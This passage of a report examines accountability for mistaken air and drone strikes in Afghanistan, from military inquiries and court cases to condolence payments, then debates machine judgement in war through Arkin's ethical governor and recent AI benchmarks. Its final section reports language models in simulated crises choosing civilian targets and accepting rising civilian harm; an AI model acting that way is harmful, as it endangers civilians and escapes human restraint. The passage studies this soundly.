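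The promise of resettlement covered 144 people, including NEI employees. A year after the strike, 11 of them were in the United States and 32 were still in Afghanistan. The other 101 were in third countries, waiting for security and immigration checks. Publicity about the money had made the wait more dangerous, because people in a collapsing economy believed the family was about to be rich.

Romal and Emal Ahmadi reached California in 2022 with their wives and Emal's surviving daughter. As of May 2023, they had received no condolence money, and a volunteer was raising funds for their living costs. Some relatives had joined them, but others were still in Afghanistan or in refugee camps in Kosovo and Qatar.

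*Kabul Drone Strike Survivors Give First Interview in the U.S*, a later Drop Site News interview with the brothers, quoted the Pentagon as saying only that it "continues to take steps to respond" to the strike. The family's lawyers described their talks with the government as constructive and confidential. Neither side appears to have announced a payment since, though a confidential settlement would not necessarily become public. In October 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Afghans Await Justice 25 Years After War Began* concluded that the United States and its coalition partners had yet to provide genuine justice or redress for grave abuses in the war.

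## Who answered for mistaken strikes: military inquiries, courts and compensation

The Pentagon disciplined no one for the Kabul strike. Six Army officers received letters of reprimand or admonishment after the Uruzgan strike. Neither case led to a criminal trial. A bombing that a German officer ordered in 2009 reached prosecutors and judges in Germany and Strasbourg, and the International Criminal Court opened an investigation of the whole war. None of these proceedings is known to have led to a criminal conviction for a mistaken air strike in Afghanistan.

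### How the American military investigates itself

American inquiries into civilian deaths usually follow Army Regulation 15-6 or another service's equivalent. A commander, known as the appointing authority, chooses an investigating officer and sets the questions, as General McChrystal did after Uruzgan. According to a U.S. Army guide to the 2006 rules, a single officer usually conducts an informal inquiry, interviewing people, collecting evidence and reporting findings and recommendations to the commander. The revised *AR 15–6* (2016) also covers legal review and how the results can be used in administrative penalties.

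The investigator can only recommend discipline, training or a new procedure, and the commander may disagree. An officer inside the military can question soldiers and watch classified video within days, which no outsider could do. But the commander who receives the report may be responsible for the orders and procedures it criticises.

The military also decides how much to publish. It often releases just a press statement or a short summary, as it did after the Kabul strike. The full Uruzgan file came out only because of a Freedom of Information request.

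*In Search of Answers* (2020), by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, is the broadest outside study of these inquiries. The researchers read 228 investigation reports from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, dating from 2002 to 2015, and interviewed current and former officers. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020), investigators visited the site in 16 percent of cases (about 36). They regularly interviewed military witnesses, but interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5 percent of cases (49).

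These percentages combine three countries and don't separate drone strikes from other incidents. Some sites were also too dangerous to visit, but staying away probably affected the results. The study cites an unpublished Pentagon analysis of Afghan cases. In 90 percent of the cases examined, investigators on the ground found civilian casualties that the first assessment from the air had missed. The cases weren't a random sample, so the figure can't be applied to all strikes, but it does show that a video showing no civilian bodies is poor evidence that there were none.

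*In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020) begins with the death of Naiz Mohamed, who went out with his son early on June 15, 2008, to dig an irrigation ditch beside a road in Paktika province. American forces sometimes mistook such digging for planting bombs. The military investigated his death, but the public heard nothing about the inquiry, as with many of the thousands that Mahanty says the military has conducted since 2001.

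In *Towards Accountability*, Ramming Chappell (2024) argues that flawed investigations undermine accountability for civilian harm. If investigators don't establish who died, a commander has little basis for punishing anyone, paying the family or changing procedures.

The current rules are better on paper. According to the Department of War, the military first reviews a report of civilian harm to see whether any American operation could have caused it. People who took no direct part in the event then make a fuller assessment, after which a commander can order a formal investigation. Anyone with relevant new information can ask the military to reconsider a closed case. In 2025 this process led Africa Command to acknowledge a teenager's death in a 2018 strike in Somalia.

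The same document also gives conflicting figures for a strike in Yemen on April 28, 2025. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text below reverses the two numbers. The published total of 153 dead in Yemen uses the table's figure. If the text is right, the total is 132.

### Why an honest mistake is seldom a war crime

Under the law of war, a strike that kills only civilians can be lawful if it resulted from a reasonable mistake. If the mistake was unreasonable, the attack may break the law, which would make the state responsible. Even then, the commander has not necessarily committed a war crime, which also requires a guilty state of mind.

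The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. A commander who believes he is attacking the Taliban has no such intention, even if he has poor grounds for that belief. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepted that recklessness could also be enough. A reckless attacker realises that the people in his sights may well be civilians and fires anyway. The judges excluded negligence, which is carelessness by someone who never recognised the risk.

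Recklessness is hard to prove when a strike involves many people, because the same person must have known about the risk and taken it anyway. In Uruzgan, the ground force commander who ordered the attack never heard that the screeners thought the convoy was leaving, so no one both knew all the doubts and made the final decision. Critics of autonomous weapons fear a similar "responsibility gap".

Military law can still punish carelessness. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training near Kandahar, killing four, after a controller told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him and his flight leader with involuntary manslaughter. It later dropped those charges, but in 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him more than $5,000. The dead were soldiers of an ally whose government was demanding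 answers. No comparable charge followed the deaths of Afghan civilians in Uruzgan or Kabul.

### The Kunduz bombing and *Hanan v. Germany*

The fullest legal examination of a mistaken air strike in Afghanistan concerns one carried out by crewed jets. Late on September 3, 2009, two fuel tankers hijacked by the Taliban were stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters had brought in villagers to drain the fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the air strike that followed.

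The German commander, whom the court calls Colonel K., had video from an aircraft overhead and an Afghan informant, who told a German captain through an interpreter that only insurgents were at the tankers. When the aircraft ran low on fuel, NATO headquarters said it would send another only if troops were in contact with the enemy. K. declared that they were, although nobody was fighting. A false impression of combat also brought aircraft to Uruzgan, but that one began with a lost word rather than a commander's false declaration.

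Two American F-15s arrived at about 1:10 a.m. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them. K. refused and ordered a strike, and at 1:49 the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. Abdul Hanan, who lived nearby, lost two sons, aged 12 and eight. The court's account mentions only one drone, which inspected the site at about 8 a.m.

Nobody has established how many people died.

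| Who counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Afghan presidential commission | 99 killed, 30 of them civilians |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | 74 civilians killed |
| German federal prosecutor | About 50 killed or injured, with more Taliban than civilians |
| German government, when it made payments | 91 killed, 11 injured |

In Germany, civilian prosecutors investigate crimes by soldiers. Federal prosecutors closed the case in April 2010 because they believed K.'s statement that he had expected to hit only insurgents. Under German law, the war crime required K. to be certain that he would cause excessive civilian harm. The prosecutors also noted that it was the middle of the night, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and the informant had been reliable before. K. had checked with the informant at least seven times, and the informant's descriptions matched the video.

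This is convincing evidence of what K. believed, but less convincing evidence that he should have believed it. All seven calls were to the same informant, so they could not independently confirm his account. The infrared video showed people only as dots of heat, so it could support his description of the scene but not his claim that everyone there was an insurgent. The prosecutor nevertheless found the attack lawful. He added that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military gain, and that any breach of NATO's stricter rules of engagement did not change his finding.

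A German parliamentary inquiry was harsher, concluding in 2011 that K. had broken some of those rules and should not have ordered the strike. But it called his decision understandable because he was trying to protect his soldiers.

Hanan asked the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg to rule on whether Germany had properly investigated the bombing, not on the bombing itself. The court first held that the European Convention on Human Rights required Germany to investigate, although the deaths had occurred in Afghanistan. Both the law of war and German law required an investigation, and Afghanistan could not prosecute K. because its agreement with the NATO-led force allowed only foreign soldiers' own countries to prosecute them.

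The court then found unanimously that the investigation had been good enough, though it criticised parts of it. K. had joined in some of the early interviews about his own strike, and only men under his command made the first inspection of the sandbank. They arrived almost 11 hours after the bombing, when the bodies were gone, but the court accepted that they could not realistically have come sooner while fighting continued in the area. The court also found it problematic, at first sight, that the prosecutor had closed the case four days after Hanan filed a complaint, without hearing him. But the judges thought that none of this affected the main evidence, since nobody could have tampered with the radio recordings and infrared images, and Hanan could not have told investigators what K. had been thinking.

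Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) welcomed the first part of the ruling but found the second unconvincing. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), a statement from a Berlin human rights group, also approved of the duty to investigate but expressed disappointment at the outcome. Three of the 17 judges objected to that duty. They feared it would discourage governments from opening investigations, and asked whether it could extend to deaths caused by allies such as the United States.

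States that are party to the Convention have a duty to investigate, but they can satisfy it easily. A government that carefully investigates what its commander believed may never have to find out how many civilians he killed. The duty doesn't bind the United States, which isn't a party to the Convention and carried out most of the drone strikes in Afghanistan.

In 2009 a German colonel chose the target of the Kunduz airstrike and American pilots released the bombs. Germany conducted the criminal investigation and paid the families. The counting rule in the Department of War's latest report would attribute the deaths to the United States, because it includes civilians hit by a weapon from an American aircraft even if a foreign controller guided it to the target.

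### Britain's one acknowledged Reaper case

The Royal Air Force began flying Reapers over Afghanistan in October 2007. Crews controlled them from Creech at first, and from 2013 also from a base in Lincolnshire. The aircraft had fired several hundred weapons by the end of 2014. The British government acknowledged civilian deaths in one of these strikes.

On March 25, 2011, a British crew attacked two pickup trucks in the Now Zad district of Helmand. According to the Ministry of Defence, the strike killed two insurgents and destroyed a large quantity of explosives, but also killed four civilians and injured two. The NATO-led force investigated and found that the crew had followed their procedures and the British rules of engagement. The ministry said the crew could not have known from the available intelligence that civilians were in the trucks.

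According to this account, the strike was lawful but based on a partly mistaken belief about who was in the trucks. Nobody outside the military could check it, because the ministry did not publish the investigation.

The claim that only one strike killed civilians is also hard to judge. British crews may have been more careful than American ones, or had easier targets. But the ministry said it could not give a reliable total for insurgents killed, because checking on the ground was difficult and dangerous. The same problem applies to civilians, so if there were other mistaken strikes, some would have been missed.

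Britain was one of five governments that submitted arguments in *Hanan*. British soldiers in Afghanistan were also under their own country's exclusive criminal jurisdiction, so the court's reasoning might well apply to a British strike. No court seems to have decided whether it applies to the Now Zad deaths.

### Alston, Emmerson and the demand for explanations

Philip Alston, an Australian law professor, was the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings until 2010. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010) argued that governments were blurring and stretching the law to justify targeted killings, meaning planned attacks on particular people. Third World Resurgence reported that he accepted that a state in an armed conflict may target fighters and civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. He objected that governments claimed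 this right too broadly and had no adequate way of accounting for its use.

The second objection applied to the CIA's drones. In remarks reported in JURIST's *UN official urges greater accountability for US drone strikes* (2010), Alston complained of a refusal to disclose "who has been killed, for what reason", and called the result a "major accountability vacuum". The CIA replied that it worked within a strict legal framework with close government oversight, and that its accountability was "real". Two months earlier, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had said in a speech that American drone attacks complied with "all applicable law, including the laws of war".

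These replies don't answer Alston's complaint. Congressional committees may have questioned the CIA closely in private, but Afghans did not learn from this why their relatives had died. The families of the three men killed at Zhawar Kili in 2002 still had no official explanation eight years later.

Ben Emmerson, a British barrister and then the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, covered drone strikes in two reports. In the first, in September 2013, he called the lack of transparency the greatest obstacle to assessing how drones affected civilians, and gave Britain's account of the 2011 strike. In the second, in early 2014, he examined about 30 strikes in several countries, including Afghanistan, in which civilians had reportedly died. He argued that whenever there is a plausible sign of civilian casualties, the state must hold a prompt, independent inquiry and publish a detailed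 explanation.

The American government moved partly in that direction. In May 2013 President Obama announced that strikes outside war zones would require near-certainty that no civilian would be hurt. That rule did not cover the fighting in Afghanistan, but his Executive Order 13732 of July 2016 did. The order directed the military to review or investigate civilian casualties using information from all relevant sources, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General. A separate part of the order required yearly public figures on strikes outside war zones, but President Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019.

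Neither government accepted all of Emmerson's demands. In March 2014 the United States and Britain voted against a UN Human Rights Council resolution that called for transparency and prompt investigations of drone strikes. They argued that the council was the wrong place to discuss particular weapons. But Emmerson's standard did not depend on the weapon, and could also have applied to the F-15 strike at Kunduz.

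### The International Criminal Court's Afghan investigation

Afghanistan joined the International Criminal Court in 2003. This gave the court jurisdiction over war crimes committed there, including crimes by citizens of countries that had not joined, such as the United States. In 2017 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked for permission to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, American soldiers and the CIA. Judges refused in April 2019, saying an investigation had little chance of success and would not serve the interests of justice. Appeals judges overruled them on March 5, 2020.

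The American part of the case concerned the torture of prisoners, and mistaken air strikes were never central to it. The prosecutor's office had examined air strikes in earlier reviews and found no reasonable basis to believe that the international forces had meant to attack civilians. There is also a gap in the Rome Statute, which makes clearly excessive civilian harm a crime only in wars between states. For most of its length, the Afghan war was fought between governments and insurgents.

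The investigation soon stalled because the Afghan government asked the court to let it handle the cases itself. The United States imposed sanctions on Bensouda in September 2020. A year later her successor, Karim Khan, asked to resume work but said he would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give other suspects lower priority. He cited his limited resources and the scale of those groups' crimes. He also mentioned the bombing of Kabul airport in August 2021, but the drone strike that killed the Ahmadis three days later was among the cases given lower priority.

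Judges let the investigation resume in October 2022. Khan's choice did not give American forces immunity, and a later prosecutor could reverse it. The main public result so far is the arrest warrants the court issued in July 2025 for the Taliban's leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada, and its chief justice, Abdul Hakim Haqqani, for persecuting women and girls. Neither man appears to be in custody. The United States sanctioned several judges in 2025, some of them explicitly for authorising the Afghan investigation.

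### Condolence payments and the right to reparation

Afghan families received money more often than a court ruling. It was usually an *ex gratia* payment, which the government makes as a favour, not because it owes anything. The Department of War describes such payments as "not required by law, not an admission of wrongdoing" and not meant to compensate the family for its loss. Because the law does not require payment, a family that gets nothing has no claim to enforce.

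Reparation differs in that it follows from a breach of the law, and the state that committed the breach has to repair the damage as far as it can. Hanan and another relative tried to claim it from Germany and lost in the country's highest civil court in 2016. The judges held that individuals cannot claim compensation directly under the law of war, and that normally only their state can. They also held that German rules on state liability did not cover the army's foreign combat operations and that, in any case, K. had not broken the law.

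The Afghan government could in theory have made such a claim. But it depended on the NATO countries for money and protection, and it is not known to have tried.

Victims' families had no better chance in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought on behalf of the families of two men killed by a drone in Yemen. The families had asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but the court considered the decision to strike a political question that judges could not review.

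One advantage of condolence payments over reparation is that a government can make them quickly and without a trial, even after a lawful mistake. Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 dead and 11 injured people at Kunduz, $510,000 in all, although its own prosecutor thought that only about 50 people had been killed or injured. If Germany had waited for proof of a breach, the families would have received nothing. It paid the same amount for an injury as for a death, and the Army paid that amount for each death in Uruzgan, which suggests that nobody was measuring individual losses.

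Compensation payments can stop. The Nation (2024) found that the American military made none in 2020 and one in 2021, although Congress had authorised up to $3 million a year.

### Pakistan's strikes in 2026

Foreign aircraft still bomb Afghanistan. Pakistan has repeatedly struck across the border, accusing the Taliban government of sheltering militants who attack Pakistan. Pajhwok Afghan News' *IHRF calls for probe into Pakistani military airstrikes in Afghanistan* (2026) reported on June 11 that the International Human Rights Foundation wanted an investigation of recent strikes on civilians. The report doesn't make clear whether drones or jets carried out the strikes.

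A larger attack followed on the night of June 28 in the eastern provinces of Paktia, Paktika and Kunar. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistani Strikes in Afghanistan Raise Civilian Casualty Concerns* (2026) reports at least 28 civilians killed and 49 wounded. IANS's *Rights body raises alarm over Pakistani airstrikes in Afghanistan, seeks independent probe* (2026) gives a Taliban spokesman's higher figures of 36 killed and 163 injured. The foundation also cited allegations that a later strike had hit rescuers.

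Pakistan said it had attacked militants behind an assault on its security forces in Karachi, but gave no details, according to IANS's *Global rights group calls for war crimes probe into Pakistani strikes* (2026). Human Rights Watch called for an impartial investigation of possible war crimes by either side, while accepting that civilian deaths don't prove a war crime. The type of aircraft is again unclear.

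On the night of September 30 Pakistan struck again, in Kunar and in the southern province of Helmand. The UN mission counted at least 10 dead, most of them children, while Pakistan said it had killed 22 terrorists (CBS News' *Afghanistan condemns Pakistan as U.N. mission says airstrikes killed 10 civilians* (2026)). Both counts could be partly true if the dead included militants as well as children, but Pakistan's omits the children. Richard Bennett, the UN's human rights expert for Afghanistan, called for accountability (Rahmati's *UN Rights Rapporteur Calls for Accountability Over Airstrikes in Kunar, Helmand* (2026)). For these strikes, too, it is not known whether Pakistan used drones or jets.

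None of these reports mentions a published Pakistani inquiry or an offer of payment. Families have even fewer ways to seek redress than after an American strike. Pakistan is not a party to the European Convention or the International Criminal Court, and its relations with the Taliban make a settlement of claims between the two governments unlikely. The court could in principle examine the strikes because they happened on Afghan territory, and the crime of causing clearly excessive harm might apply if judges treated the conflict as a war between states. But it would need evidence from a country whose rulers it is seeking to arrest, and in February 2025 the Taliban said they did not recognise its authority.

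## Two Afghan incidents used to test the idea of machine judgement in war

Two occasions when American forces held their fire in Afghanistan became standard examples in the argument over autonomous weapons. In 2006, officers watching a drone's video decided not to bomb a crowd of Taliban in a cemetery. The roboticist Ronald Arkin used this incident to argue that software could enforce the rules of war. In 2004, a team of snipers let a small girl walk away after she had scouted their position for the enemy. Paul Scharre, a member of the team, used that decision to argue that obeying the rules isn't always enough.

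### The crowd in the cemetery

In July 2006 an American drone filmed rows of men standing near a vehicle on open ground in southern Afghanistan. NBC News published a still from the video and described the men as 190 Taliban. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the military considered bombing them, watched them for "a significant period of time" and concluded that they were in a cemetery, probably holding a funeral for insurgents killed nearby earlier that day.

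An Army officer told NBC that "we were so excited" to find the group, but that they were then frustrated because the rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. The military's statement gave no reason for holding fire, adding only that the Taliban had killed innocent people during a funeral and that coalition forces held themselves to a higher standard. The officers may have held fire because of the rule about cemeteries or because they were unwilling to bomb a funeral, but Arkin's software had a rule only about the location.

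### How the ethical governor works

Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype of his "ethical governor" with Army funding and tested it in a computer simulation around 2009. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It can block an attack or change the weapon and the aim, but it cannot start an attack.

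1. **A proposed attack.** The program that controls the drone finds a target and proposes to fire. In the tests it did this for every identified enemy, so that the governor would have something to stop.
2. **The evidence.** The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into short statements, such as that the target is near a hospital. The design also calls for a certainty score for each identification, which must reach a threshold that people set before the mission.
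3. **The prohibitions.** The governor compares the statements with a list of forbidden attacks, taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
4. **The obligations.** If nothing forbids the attack, the governor looks for an order that requires it, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without such an order it blocks the attack, even a lawful one.
5. **The estimate of civilian harm.** The governor tries different weapons and release points and looks for the one that would destroy the target with the least death and damage. It then checks the result against a table of how much harm each level of military importance can justify.
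6. **The human override.** When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible. The design lets an operator override rules, but changing the ones that encode the law of war takes a special "two-key" permission.

In a later paper for the United Nations, Arkin defined lethal autonomy as attacking a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. He used "in the loop" much more loosely than usual, arguing that a human would still be in the loop "at the highest level" because someone gives the robot its mission.

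### What the software had to be told

In the simulated cemetery case, a drone armed with four Hellfires and two 500-pound bombs came across enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed to attack. The governor matched the situation to a rule about cultural landmarks and blocked the attack at that step, so it never checked the obligations or estimated civilian harm. The drone continued its mission.

This is what the Americans did in July 2006, but the simulation supplied most of the answer in advance.

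| Statement given to the governor | What people had to work out in 2006 |
|---|---|
| The target is identified as the enemy | Whether some 190 men seen from the air were all fighters, or some were relatives of the dead |
| The target is inside the permitted "kill zone" | Where attacks were allowed that day |
| The target is near a cultural landmark | That this open ground was a cemetery, and that a cemetery deserved protection |

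Whoever turned the law into code also changed it slightly. The plain-language rule forbids attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings, while the logical version blocks an attack on any identified target close to such property. The broader version protected the mourners because they, not the graves, were the target.

That version contains nothing about funerals. If the same men had gathered in a field, the governor would have allowed the attack, as long as the orders required it and the expected civilian harm was low enough. The governor would also have protected fighters who were shooting from behind the gravestones. Pentagon officials told CBS News that they could not promise to avoid such places, because militants often take cover in them. An operator could override the rule in such cases, but might be as excited as the officer who spoke to NBC.

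Arkin's team also tested the governor on an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It approved the attack because the table allowed a little civilian harm for a target of that importance. The team had made up the figures for the demonstration. In a real system, whoever filled in the table would decide in advance how much civilian harm was acceptable for each level of target importance.

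### Sharkey on sensors and civilians

Noel Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, objected that the governor depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Alone, it could not distinguish "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin had taken it as a premise that machines would eventually identify targets accurately, but Sharkey saw no evidence for this. Cameras and infrared sensors might show that something was a person, he wrote, but not much more. The Israeli Harpy drone can recognise an enemy radar and dive into it, but cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school.

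Sharkey did not think better sensors would be enough for machines to tell civilians from combatants. The law defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, which doesn't tell a programmer what features a machine should detect. Soldiers use common sense about what people are doing and why, and Sharkey suspected that computers might never match it. He accepted that within fifty years machines might be able to make some limited distinctions in narrow circumstances.

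The argument about definitions is dated, because programmers no longer have to write down what a civilian looks like. Software can learn to classify people from labelled examples, but someone still has to supply the labels. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons can deliver their promised precision only if people first sort potential targets into categories. In Afghanistan, the people watching the video would have done much of the sorting, and software trained on their judgements would have learned their mistakes. The Uruzgan crew, for example, put every adult man into the category "military-age male".

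Sharkey also split proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that will hurt the fewest civilians, and the American military already had software for it, nicknamed "bugsplat". The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is worth any civilian deaths. The governor works on the easy problem when it searches for a release point, but the answer to the hard one is already built into the table. Sharkey overstated the case in writing that the governor had no means of inference, because the prototype contained a simple logic program, though it could reason only from the statements it received.

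*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers such objections by arguing that the law mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. A machine that can't recognise a civilian may still be lawful where there are none. Scharre gives the example of an autonomous vessel hunting submarines. A large metal object deep underwater won't be a school, though it may be a friendly submarine. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow likewise finds the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings stronger than critics admit, but he still thinks something is ethically wrong with it. The argument from restricted settings works well for the open sea but helps much less in an Afghan village.

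### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

In a passage quoted in lecture slides from Tufts University, Arkin wrote that he did not expect an unmanned system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", but he expected it to behave more ethically than soldiers. He cited a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army's Surgeon General, apparently the same one that Lisa Shay used to argue against giving those troops armed robots. A soldier under fire may shoot too early to save his own life. Because a robot does not need to protect itself, its designers could make it wait until it had identified its target with certainty, even if the enemy destroyed it first. Arkin admitted that designers might not choose to do this.

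Some of the worst conduct in Afghanistan supports Arkin's low opinion of human restraint. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues cite an official Australian inquiry that found credible evidence that 25 service members were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners. They also cite Sergeant Alexander Blackman, a British marine who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Because Blackman knew the rule and ignored it, a lock on the weapon is a more promising remedy than more legal training, if the lock can recognise a wounded prisoner and the soldier can't switch it off.

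But fear and cruelty don't explain most of the mistaken drone strikes. The Uruzgan drone crew and the commander of the Kabul strike cell were far from the scene and misread what they saw. If they had entered their targets as identified enemies, a governor would probably have allowed the strikes. A certainty threshold fixed in advance might have helped in Uruzgan, where the crew was hoping to find weapons, but only if someone less eager had scored the certainty.

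Sharkey answered that even if some soldiers behave badly, it doesn't follow that machines would behave better. He wanted the money spent on training soldiers and holding them to account. He also thought Arkin's vocabulary misled people. Arkin's design includes a variable called "guilt", which goes up with each violation that people report to the machine. When it reaches a limit, the weapon stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat, and suggested that nobody would have mistaken it for a conscience if Arkin had called it a "weapons disabler".

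### The girl with the goats

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes the other incident, which comes from his own service as an Army Ranger. Burt (2018), in *Book review*, dates the incident to 2004. Scharre later worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

His team climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night to watch for Taliban fighters crossing over. At sunrise, the men found that they had very little cover and that the nearby village knew they were there. A girl of about five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long circle around the men, watching them. They heard the chirp of a radio and realised that she was reporting on them. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. The gunfight that followed brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

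Afterwards the men discussed what to do if it happened again. They thought they might catch the person, search for a radio, and work out how long they had before the enemy came. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it, because it sets no minimum age for a combatant and she was scouting for the enemy. But he thinks it would have been wrong, because she was a small child whom adults had forced into the war. He told Freethink that a robot programmed "to comply perfectly with the laws of war" would have killed her.

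### Could the snipers lawfully have shot her?

*Targeting people* (2019), by the campaign group Article 36, sets out the rule that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Radioing soldiers' position to fighters who are about to attack them would normally count. That supports Scharre, but it makes her a civilian taking part in the fighting, not a "combatant", as he calls her. Once she had stopped and gone home with her goats, she was protected again.

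When the soldiers learned about the radio also matters. In Scharre's talk they seem to have realised "later", while in Burt's summary they realised as the girl circled them. If they were unsure at the time, the law required them to treat her as a civilian, and they had good reason to be unsure about a child herding goats.

Lawyers disagree about how much a target's age should count. According to *L’attaque directe d’enfants-soldats en droit international humanitaire* (2018), the law hardly addresses attacks on child soldiers, which has left armies to improvise. Canada adopted what was said to be the first official military doctrine on child soldiers only in 2017. An essay published by the Royal Society of Canada argues that the law already contains enough to support a separate approach to targeting children. It contrasts this with the position of Sri Lanka's government, which insisted that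 a child who took up arms was a target. The government's aircraft bombed an alleged rebel training camp and reportedly killed 61 minors, most of them girls.

International Criminal Court judges have held that a child's membership of an armed group does not by itself prove that the child took part in the fighting. *Do Child Soldiers Remain Civilians?* (Opinio Juris, 2016) discusses this ruling in a case about rape and sexual slavery, not air strikes or snipers. The ruling would not settle the girl's case, because the evidence against her was what she did.

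*Targeting child soldiers* questions Scharre's answer. People at a conference had tended to say that shooting a child soldier was legal but immoral outside combat or self-defence, and the essay questions whether law and morality can be separated so neatly. The snipers' plan for next time suggests how the two might be connected. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues list necessity among the traditional principles of just conduct in war. Under this principle, soldiers should use force only where they need it, even against enemy fighters. If two Rangers could have caught a five-year-old, they did not need to shoot her. Lawyers differ on how far the law itself requires capture in such a case.

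### Would a machine have fired?

Scharre's prediction holds for a machine ordered to attack everyone it lawfully can. The law permits attacks on fighters but doesn't require them, and Arkin's governor distinguishes permission from obligation. Even if the governor had classed the girl as a lawful target, it would have blocked the shot unless someone had entered an obligation to attack scouts. A commander worried about ambushes might well have done so.

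Programmers could also add a rule against firing on young children. This case makes the need for that rule obvious in hindsight, but nobody can list every similar case in advance, and the snipers held back without any such rule. The machine would also have to judge age, which the people watching the Uruzgan convoy could not do reliably. If insurgents learned of the rule, they would have a reason to send more children.

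However, the snipers are not a fair sample of human judgement. The Predator pilot in the Uruzgan case took a child's help loading a vehicle as a sign of guilt. A machine with a simple rule about children would have done better than that pilot, as long as it relied on what the screeners reported.

### Tests of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Arkin's governor received its facts as ready-made statements. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a description of a battle and look for the relevant rules themselves. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with problems such as human shields and cultural sites. Each model recommended a course of action, and other software scored the recommendation against checklists that military lawyers had written.

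| Model | Recommendations that complied with the law | Legal constraints the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small enough for a laptop) | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent of the violations. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly broke the law because they failed to recognise that it applied. Arkin's simulation skipped this recognition step. Their conclusion is plausible but not proved, since the stronger models were better at both recognising rules and following them. The scores should also be treated with some caution because three of the nine models tested were also used as judges. Companies have released stronger models since the tests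 in early 2026.

The results weaken Sharkey's claim that machines can't apply the law without a definition they can compute. They don't resolve his objection about sensors, because the models read text that people had prepared, whereas the Uruzgan crew made its mistakes while putting images into words. They don't resolve Scharre's objection either, because the compliance score measures legality. If he is right about the law, a model that recommended shooting the girl could have passed.

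In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three older models ran countries through 90 simulated crises and chose what to attack. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The civilian toll the models accepted also rose as the crises went on, from an average score of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models became less careful even though they had nothing to fear, perhaps because they were continuing the pattern of an escalating story. This runs against Arkin's expectation that machines would stay steady where soldiers grow angry or afraid.

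Armies currently use much of this technology to advise people, which should in principle leave room for restraint like the snipers'. In experiments in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI labels on the screen. The labels made no significant difference, but the scenes were simple and the participants relied on what they could see for themselves.

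Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that testing a model alone reveals little about how soldiers will use it under pressure, and that militaries should test the model, the operators and the pace of work together. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. In July 2006 the Americans had to watch for a long time before they understood that the men were standing in a cemetery, and with only 20 seconds they could have done little more than trust the label on the screen.

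## Rules for autonomous weapons: the Pentagon directive and the Geneva talks

Arkin and Scharre took their examples from Afghanistan, but neither the policy section of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons nor the reported wording from the Geneva talks names the country. Since 2012, American policy has allowed autonomous weapons after a review by senior officials. States have discussed limits on these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to work out an "instrument" by 2028, but did not settle whether it will be binding.

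### From remote pilots to machines that choose

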